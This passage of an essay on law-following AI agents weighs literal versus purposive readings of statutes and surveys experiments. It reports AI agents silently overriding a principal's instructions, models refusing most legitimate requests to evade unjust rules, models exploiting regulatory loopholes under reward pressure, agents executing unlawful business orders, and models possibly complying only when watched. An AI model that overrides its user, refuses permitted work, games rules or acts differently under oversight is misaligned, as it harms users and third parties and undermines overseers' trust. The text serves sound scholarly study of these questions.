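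These two restraints belong to different jobs, which helps with the question the workshop left open. A judge has to choose between the parties' readings, while a lawyer may argue for any reading that isn't frivolous. Elmer's lawyers could properly rely on the words of the statute even though they lost. An agent that works for a private person is more like the lawyer. It needs to understand both the textualist and purposivist readings so that it can warn its principal, but it usually doesn't have to decide which is right. Kolt and colleagues' example of an AI assistant handling financial transactions supports this, since they would have it stay within the authority its user has given it and ask her when its instructions are unclear.

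### The case for agents that serve a law's purpose

Lawyers have always looked for gaps in statutes, but their fees limit how many people use the gaps they find. Suppose a gap in the tax code would save an ordinary taxpayer $500, and an adviser charges $2,000 to arrange the transaction. Hardly any ordinary taxpayer will use the gap, and the legislature can sensibly leave it open. If an AI agent can arrange the same transaction for $5, ten million people might use it in a year, and the government would lose $5 billion even though the statute had not changed.

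Kolt and colleagues observe that legislators generally did not design existing laws for the decisions of billions of AI agents. They also cite work on "legal zero-days", or previously undiscovered weaknesses in the law. They think an AI system exploiting loopholes might not differ much from a lawyer doing so. That may be true of any single transaction, but lawmakers have relied on most people never trying it. Congress has still not closed even the well-known gap for cryptocurrency.

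A literal reading can also harm other people. Suppose a law gives sick pay to anyone who works at least 30 hours a week, and an agent that plans shifts for thousands of cafés cuts everyone to 29.5 hours. A waitress who read the law before taking her job, and counted on sick pay, now has to work when she is ill or lose her wages. Like her employer, she has applied the law to her own life, and on Waldron's account she has the same rank. It would be odd to protect the employer's dignity in interpreting the law while ignoring hers.

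In *The Dignity of Legislation* (1999), Waldron also defended the dignity of legislatures, complaining that legal philosophers admire courts and look down on lawmaking by elected assemblies. If agents search every new statute for ways around it, they treat it as a mere obstacle rather than as a text that divided legislators managed to pass. A purposivist agent could claim to show the legislature more respect than the agent's own principal does.

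Together these are good reasons for an agent to refuse some lawful work, but weaker reasons for it to put its own reading of the law into effect. The 30-hour threshold was probably a compromise between legislators who wanted sick pay for everyone and legislators who wanted none. An agent that quietly gave sick pay to people working 25 hours, because the law is meant to protect workers, would override that compromise as well as the employer. If the agent instead openly declined to help the employer avoid the law by cutting everyone's hours, the threshold would stay where the legislature put it, and the employer could still make the cuts without the agent's help.

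O'Keefe and colleagues report that participants in the workshop overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots meet the traditional conditions for fiduciary duties, the strict duties of loyalty that a trustee owes. One suggestion was that AI systems owe these duties to many parties, perhaps including the general public. The waitress would then have a claim on her employer's agent. But an agent that owed loyalty to both of them would have to decide between them, and unlike a court, it might never hear from her.

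An agent's developer could also tell the legislature about the problem. Kolt and colleagues suggest using AI systems to find loopholes so that lawmakers can close them. A company could report that thousands of employers had asked for the same change in working hours, without naming any of them, and leave the decision to people with the authority to make it. Reporting works better when the loss can be recovered later. Congress can recover some lost tax by backdating a change, as one of the cryptocurrency bills would, but the waitress can't get back the weeks she worked while ill. The case for refusing in the meantime is therefore stronger when the loss falls on someone like her.

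Finally, it is hard to check whether an agent serves a law's purpose. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and their co-authors admit that current training methods can't guarantee a law-following agent, even when developers sincerely want one. Some critics fear that capable agents will obey the law during testing and break it when oversight weakens, so that a legal requirement would reward the appearance of compliance. This problem affects every version of the proposal, but it is worse for purposive agents. A tester can easily check whether an agent paid people who worked 30 hours, but to check whether it served the purpose of the sick-pay law, the tester first has to decide what that purpose was.

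### When a refusal amounts to governing

A more basic doubt is whether Waldron's account applies to these agents. He describes how officials should treat the people they govern, and an AI assistant that declines to sell a coin isn't governing anybody. Similarly, a locksmith who refuses to open a door for a man who can't prove he lives there may be wrong about him, but isn't governing him.

Waldron's account applies directly when the agent works for the state, and there it supports law-following AI. It would be strange to exempt the AI prison warden from Fuller's demand that officials follow the published law. The account also gives a reason to be careful about purposive readings by such agents. If an AI tax official rejected every loss on a coin because Congress must have meant to cover coins, it would be governing investors by a norm that Congress had not enacted. Investors would at least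 need to know the official's reading and be able to challenge it in court.

With a private agent, much depends on how many other agents refuse.

If one company openly decides that its agents won't help with crypto wash sales, the objection from dignity is weak, since the investor can go elsewhere. The company, like an accountant, is entitled to a view about what it helps people do.

A near-universal industry practice is more worrying, though not for every kind of refusal. O'Keefe and colleagues note that OpenAI's published rules for its models in February 2025 required them to comply with applicable laws, and that Anthropic had trained its models to avoid helping with illegal activity. A universal refusal to commit extortion would not take away any decision that the law had left to individuals. But if every company's agents adopt the same disputed reading of a tax statute, people who depend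 on agents will in practice live under a reading that no legislature voted for and that they may have no tribunal to contest. Kolt and colleagues warn that organisations that control AI systems could exercise arbitrary power over their users, much as platform companies can.

Competition may prevent this. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and their co-authors expect plenty of demand for agents that cut legal corners, so there should also be customers for agents that merely take bold but arguable legal positions. But fear of lawsuits might push all the companies towards the same cautious policy. That would not make them governments, but it would be reasonable to demand some of the same things of them, such as publishing their readings of disputed laws and giving users a way to appeal against a refusal.

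The state can also influence private agents without legislating what they must refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that government agents might refuse to deal with any agent that lacks proof that it follows the law. They also consider chips that would run only certified agents. In theory, a taxpayer could still use an uncertified agent, but she couldn't file her return through it. If certification required a particular reading of a disputed statute, the state would be using a private product to impose that reading.

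Waldron's account applies fully to a legal mandate, because the state would be deciding what people's agents may do for them. A mandate limited to clear and serious crimes would still be easy to justify. The state already forbids human assistants to help with those crimes, and a would-be extortionist has no dignified judgment to protect. A mandate to obey the spirit of every law would be much harder to justify. It would stop people from acting on arguable readings of the law before any court had considered those readings, and someone would have to decide in advance what each law was for.

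That person could have enormous power. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a single district judge changing the interpretation that every law-following agent must use. They suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. A panel would reduce one eccentric judge's influence, but its mistakes would still affect everybody at once. When most state courts declined to follow *Riggs*, by contrast, people could compare the results. Kolt and colleagues also value people's ability to resist the law and worry about AI systems that never contest an established interpretation.

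The objection from dignity therefore gains force even without a mandate when no available agent will help a person act on an arguable reading of the law and the task is too difficult to do alone. A mandate strengthens the objection because it removes the hope that a competitor will offer something different and makes the state responsible. A legislature could avoid much of the problem by requiring agents to refuse only clear violations. For disputed tax questions, it could also require at least some providers to file a properly disclosed claim if the taxpayer has read the warning and decided to go ahead.

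## How language models respond to questionable rules and loopholes

Whether a legislature should guarantee people help with disputed claims depends partly on how AI models already respond to requests for such help. The closest evidence comes from experiments on related questions, such as whether models help people evade unjust rules and whether they exploit loopholes when doing so is advantageous.

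### Requests to break an unjust rule

Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested whether models distinguish rules that deserve obedience from rules that don't in *Blind Refusal*. They had Google's Gemini write 1,290 requests, each from an imaginary person who wants help breaking a rule. The rule might be a housing policy that discriminates by family status, or a workplace rule that the employer changed retroactively.

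Most of the requests involve what Pattison and colleagues call a "defeated" rule, meaning one whose claim to obedience has been undermined. Whoever imposed the rule may have lacked the authority, the rule may be unjust or absurd, or the person may have a compelling reason for an exception. Those in charge may also have applied a sound rule unfairly, such as by enforcing it selectively or denying any appeal, which Fuller and Waldron would recognise as failures of legality. The control requests concern just rules that are properly applied, and a model should decline to help people evade them.

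Automated checks discarded requests that gave a model a separate reason to refuse, such as forgery, and kept only those where a politically moderate person would immediately see the injustice. Two human reviewers then approved 98% of a sample of 200.

The researchers put the requests to 18 model versions from seven families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. GPT-5.4 sorted the replies into usable help, flat refusals and deflections, without being told which model had written each one. A deflection offers sympathy, general information or a suggestion to try legal channels, but leaves the person unable to do what they asked. Human reviewers sorted a sample of 200 replies almost identically.

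Across 19,430 evaluations of defeated rules, the models gave usable help 24.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the controls. So they did respond to whether a rule deserved obedience, but they still turned down about three requests in four. The refusals were only partly explained by danger, because the models refused 59.6% of the requests that another automated check classed as safe. That check flagged the other 57.4% of defeated-rule requests as needing knowledge that could itself be harmful, such as how to breach computer security.

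These refusal figures combine flat refusals with deflections. The difference matters on Waldron's account because a reply that tells a tenant how to challenge the housing policy points her towards a hearing. The researchers deliberately excluded requests for help with a complaint or with finding a lawyer, so a model that refused to help her break the rule might still have helped her contest it. That help would be of little use to someone whose complaint was that nobody would hear an appeal.

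Pattison and colleagues also found that in 56.5% of the refusals, the model considered whether the rule deserved to be obeyed. They conclude that models can often reason about a rule's legitimacy but refuse anyway. Human reviewers thought GPT-5.4 identified such reasoning too readily, so the true share is probably lower, but many of these models evidently did more than react to a forbidden word.

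No model often helped people facing bad rules while consistently refusing to help people get around good ones. Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of the defeated-rule requests, but also with 33.5% of the controls. The GPT-5.4 versions helped with 7.7% to 10.8% of the defeated-rule requests, and letting the main version reason before answering made no real difference.

These percentages do not apply to the investor's coin trade. Everyone in the study asks for help breaking a rule, whereas she wants to do something that the words of section 1091 permit but that may go against its purpose. The study also excludes rules whose injustice is debatable, and people disagree about crypto wash sales. A model that would not help a tenant deceive her landlord might still help the investor with her trade.

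### Loopholes found in pursuit of a score

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) studied conduct that obeys a rule's words while defeating its purpose. They built 72 simulated settings in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. Thirty-two reconstruct real regulations as they stood before authorities closed known loopholes. Another 20 contain invented rules with a planted loophole, and the last 20 move those invented rules into fictional worlds.

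The experiment uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that earn high rewards. The model reads the rules and the scoring system and writes a plan, without being told to look for loopholes. A second model translates the plan into actions and works out their consequences in the simulation. Better outcomes earn higher rewards. When a plan exploits a loophole, the system adds a rule to close it, and plans that break an added rule earn nothing.

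In the 32 historical settings, the main model rediscovered 61.25% of the gaps that real authorities had later closed. Four other models trained in the same way found between 46% and 52%. Some of these loopholes had appeared in news reports and policy documents, so the models may have been trained on them before the experiment. That is less likely to explain the whole result, because the main model also found about 52% of the gaps in the invented rules.

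The training seems to have mattered less than the paper's title suggests. The same number of plans drawn from the untrained model covered 53.75% of the historical gaps. In the fictional worlds, the untrained model did better than the trained one. Asking a capable model to get the best score under a set of rules may be enough to produce many loopholes, even if no company trains it on the results.

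Models also often refused when the researchers asked them outright for weaknesses in a set of rules, but almost never when the task was to achieve a high score. When Liu and colleagues asked the trained model to examine the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37% of them as exploitative. An adviser like that might propose a plan that depended on a gap in the law without warning the investor, so she could not decide whether to take the risk.

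Multiplying the penalties by as much as twenty delayed the first successful loophole but left the total number found almost unchanged. Many of the added rules addressed the wording of the last plan and left the underlying weakness in place, as a statute may when legislators draft it in response to one scandal.

In a setting based on American drug patents, the loopholes the trained model found led to fixes in roughly the same order as the real reforms, a 2003 statute and a 2013 Supreme Court decision. Later fixes resembled bills that Congress has not passed. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest testing draft rules this way before they take effect, with experts checking the results. This would apply Kolt and colleagues' idea of using AI to find loopholes for lawmakers to close.

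The experiment's scoring rewarded outcomes and gave no credit for respecting a rule's purpose, so even a model that understood the purpose perfectly would have scored higher by ignoring it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that models fail to understand purposes, but it does show what to expect from an agent whose principal or developer cares only about the result.

A principal's instructions can have loopholes too. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) designed tests in which a model could take advantage of an ambiguous request from its user. An agent that did this to the investor would be exploiting the wording of her instructions against her, just as a literal-minded tax planner exploits the wording of a statute against the legislature.

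### Businesses that order something illegal

Most people who asked for help in *Blind Refusal* more or less said they wanted to break a rule. But in a business, an illegal order can look like ordinary work. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* (Aithos Foundation, 2026) reports tests of such orders on the foundation's platform, LARA. An AI agent in a simulated European business can send emails, manage customer records and make telephone calls, and it receives an order that would break the EU's AI Act or its data-protection law. In one scenario, a telecoms agent handling a routine upgrade has instructions to collect details of the customer's lifestyle for advertisers. In another, an agent has a chance to sell a premium package to an elderly customer who has misunderstood a notification.

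In the original tests of 18 models, legal compliance rates ranged from 14% to 56%. Critics asked why a model should follow European law if nobody had told it to. Aithos therefore repeated the tests, this time telling the models to obey that law and giving them the relevant statutory text and worked examples of the violations to avoid. Average compliance rose from 31% to 44%, and the best model reached about 70%.

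Readers of the report objected that its title is misleading, because the agents did not decide on their own to break the law. The business told them both to obey the law and to do something illegal. One reader replied that such contradictions are realistic, since a legal department might write one instruction and a marketing department the other. Both points are fair. The tests show that a company can sincerely tell its agent to follow the law and the agent can still carry out an unlawful order from someone else in the company, but they don't show agents looking for laws to break.

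Many of the agents in LARA carried out the specific order and set aside the company's general decision to comply. This also fails to respect a principal's judgment, but in a different way from the silent tax agent, which overrode a specific order because of its own reading of a law. Much of the harm falls on the customer, who never had a chance to object.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, looked for the causes of such failures by having 12 models advise on office purchases. An employee wanted toner cartridges. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, and the cheapest one with an environmental certificate charged $5,200. When the researchers told the models only that a state regulation required certified suppliers, ten of the 12 chose a certified supplier every time. When they added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, the same as the difference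 in price, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%, although five models still complied every time.

A model that behaves as Gemini 3 Flash did there resembles O'Keefe and colleagues' AI henchman, since it weighs a legal requirement against a saving. Waldron's account of law instead assumes that people can take a norm as a guide even when breaking it would be cheaper. But an agent's calculation may be easier to catch than a person's. In 94% of more than 6,000 violations, the model's stated reasoning included the rule, so a manager who read the recommendation could have overruled it. The recommendation omitted the rule in the remaining violations, which came mainly from a few models.

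LARA and *Blind Refusal* used different models and scoring, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Even so, models refused to help most people who faced an obviously unjust rule, yet often carried out businesses' unlawful requests. A plausible explanation is that models react strongly to requests that look like rule-breaking and much less to unlawful requests that look routine. Liu and colleagues' experiment supports this, since models refused frequently under one wording of the task and almost never under another.

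### Guide dogs, parrots and war criminals

Other experiments test more directly whether models follow the letter of a rule or its spirit. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) used simple rules such as a restaurant's ban on dogs, which the owner introduced to stop unruly pets disturbing customers. Read literally, this rule excludes a blind man's guide dog even though it is well trained, and allows a squawking parrot even though it would disturb customers.

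The researchers tested 13 models in five experiments and compared their answers with those of ordinary people. Both the text and the purpose of a rule affected the models' judgments about whether someone had broken it, and the text generally had more effect. The same was true for stories that were still unpublished when the first group of models was trained, so the models could not simply have remembered people's answers. Changing the instructions or reversing the answer scale did not remove either effect.

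In one experiment, the typical correlation between a model's average answers and people's was about 0.91. Easy cases partly explain this high figure. In half of the stories, the rule's text and purpose lead to the same answer, and almost anyone can tell, for example, that a noisy dog breaks a ban on dogs.

Models differed widely when a rule's text and purpose conflicted. In another experiment, Claude 3 Opus classified at least 89% of cases that went against only the text as violations, but at most 24% of cases that went against only the purpose. Gemini 1.5 Pro classified between 54% and 70% of the text-only cases as violations, and just under half of the purpose-only cases. If models differed this much over section 1091, the investor's advice about her coin could depend on which company's assistant she used.

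A model that favours a rule's letter over its spirit may be responding as many people would. In *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues report a survey experiment at 15 sites in different cultures. They found a widespread preference for the letter, though its strength varied markedly between sites. Legal experts were more inclined than lay people to disregard their moral view of what someone had done.

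Yet judges don't always put such views aside. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that researchers had already tried on law students and professional judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the decisions of GPT-4o and the students, but sympathy did not. The professional judges responded to sympathy rather than precedent, although the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes the influence of the defendant's character on them as marginal. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked.

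This result is not evidence that GPT-4o ignored the purpose of the law. A defendant's good character may have nothing to do with a statute's purpose, and following precedent can mean following an earlier court's purposive reading. In *Riggs*, Judge Gray sympathized with the aunts but voted against them. If he was wrong about inheritance law, it was not because he refused to be moved by sympathy.

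Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o and two newer models with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced legal rules against justice in the particular case, but the models mostly did not. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, and when told to do justice, they disregarded the law. Asking a model to predict what judges would decide made it somewhat less rigid, though still much more rigid than people. The reduction in rigidity slightly strengthens O'Keefe and colleagues' case for having agents predict courts' decisions.

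Katz and Zamir's finding matters for AI intermediaries because the user often does not write the model's instructions. If a few words in those instructions can switch a model from applying the law to pursuing justice, the company that writes them may decide a question that the user thinks the model is considering on its merits.

On harder questions of meaning, models may also be poor guides to how people read a text. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found at best a moderate correlation between models' answers and people's on questions like those in American courts, where judges often ask how an ordinary speaker would understand a statute. The paper argues that models' answers are not reliable enough to settle such questions, given the stakes, though some judges and scholars had hoped that training on vast amounts of text would make this possible.

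### What the companies tell their models

Developers publish rules for how people may use their models, but these rules do not necessarily specify what the model should do. Aithos found that only OpenAI's *Model Spec* and Anthropic's constitution contained real commitments about how the model itself should behave. The other companies' policies mainly set out what customers must not do.

The difference may have some practical effect, since models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke their makers' policies least often in the LARA tests. The rates for individual models ranged from 2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to 79% for xAI's Grok 4.3. AI judges produced these figures, and Aithos did not have a compliance lawyer check them, as it did for breaches of European law. The policies are also often vague, so small differences between companies mean little.

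According to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier version of the Model Spec barred models from promoting, facilitating or engaging in illegal activity, while the February 2025 version barred them from breaking the law themselves. The newer rule gives a model more room to advise than to act. An assistant that explains the arguments for claiming a loss on a coin has broken no law, even if the investor later loses in court, but an agent that files her return needs to determine whether the filing itself is lawful.

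OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced the 2025 version, said that one part of the document was meant to cover every reason for refusing a request. A complete public list would do some of what Fuller wanted published laws to do for citizens, by letting users learn in advance what a model would refuse and complain if it refused for some other reason.

*Our approach to the Model Spec*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, explains why the company wants models to follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users instead of pursuing the good of humanity on their own. If OpenAI trained models to obey only the instructions that OpenAI thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The same reasoning counts against an agent that drops the investor's deduction because it thinks crypto wash sales are bad for the country. It is less clear what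 OpenAI would want from an agent that sincerely believed the existing statute covered these sales.

The explanation also says that when it is unclear how the *Model Spec* applies, its preamble should help settle the question. OpenAI thus wants models to read its own rules purposively. That may be sensible, but some of the purposes are the company's own. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. If that goal influenced how an agent handled a disputed deduction, the investor would bear the consequences of OpenAI's caution, and she should at least be told so. Despite OpenAI's stated respect for users' autonomy, *Blind Refusal* found that the GPT-5.4 family was the most restrictive of all those tested.

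### Whose reading does the user end up with?

The experiments give more support to the worry that models ignore a rule's purpose when pursuing a goal than to the worry that they impose a purpose on their users. Nunes and colleagues show that models can take account of a rule's spirit, so ignorance of it is not the main problem. Liu and colleagues' model disregarded the spirit because its score depended on other things. In *Blind Refusal*, the models mostly declined to help, which left the person free to act without them, and many discussed the rule's faults before declining.

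The best reason to expect substitution comes from ordinary legal questions, where a model doesn't have to refuse anything. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) considers a judge who asks a model about a contested word, as the American judge Kevin Newsom did with "landscaping". The answer adopts one view of what the word should cover and leaves out the competing readings, but it looks like a report of fact. Oliver had much the same experience with the tax agency's questions about his trip.

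*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* identifies a risk but does not measure how often it occurs. Nunes and colleagues, and also Katz and Zamir, found that models' answers varied less than people's, which makes the risk more serious. Someone who asks several accountants about a disputed deduction may learn of the dispute because the accountants disagree, but if they ask one model several times, they may get the same reading each time and reasonably conclude that the law is settled.

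None of these experiments could have detected the silent tax agent. *Blind Refusal* examined replies to people who wanted to break rules, and LARA counted a refusal as a success. Researchers looking for substitution would have to give agents lawful orders that arguably conflict with a statute's purpose, let them complete the work, and compare what they did with what they told the user. A tester could start with the case of the investor's coin and check whether the $20,000 loss appears on the return.
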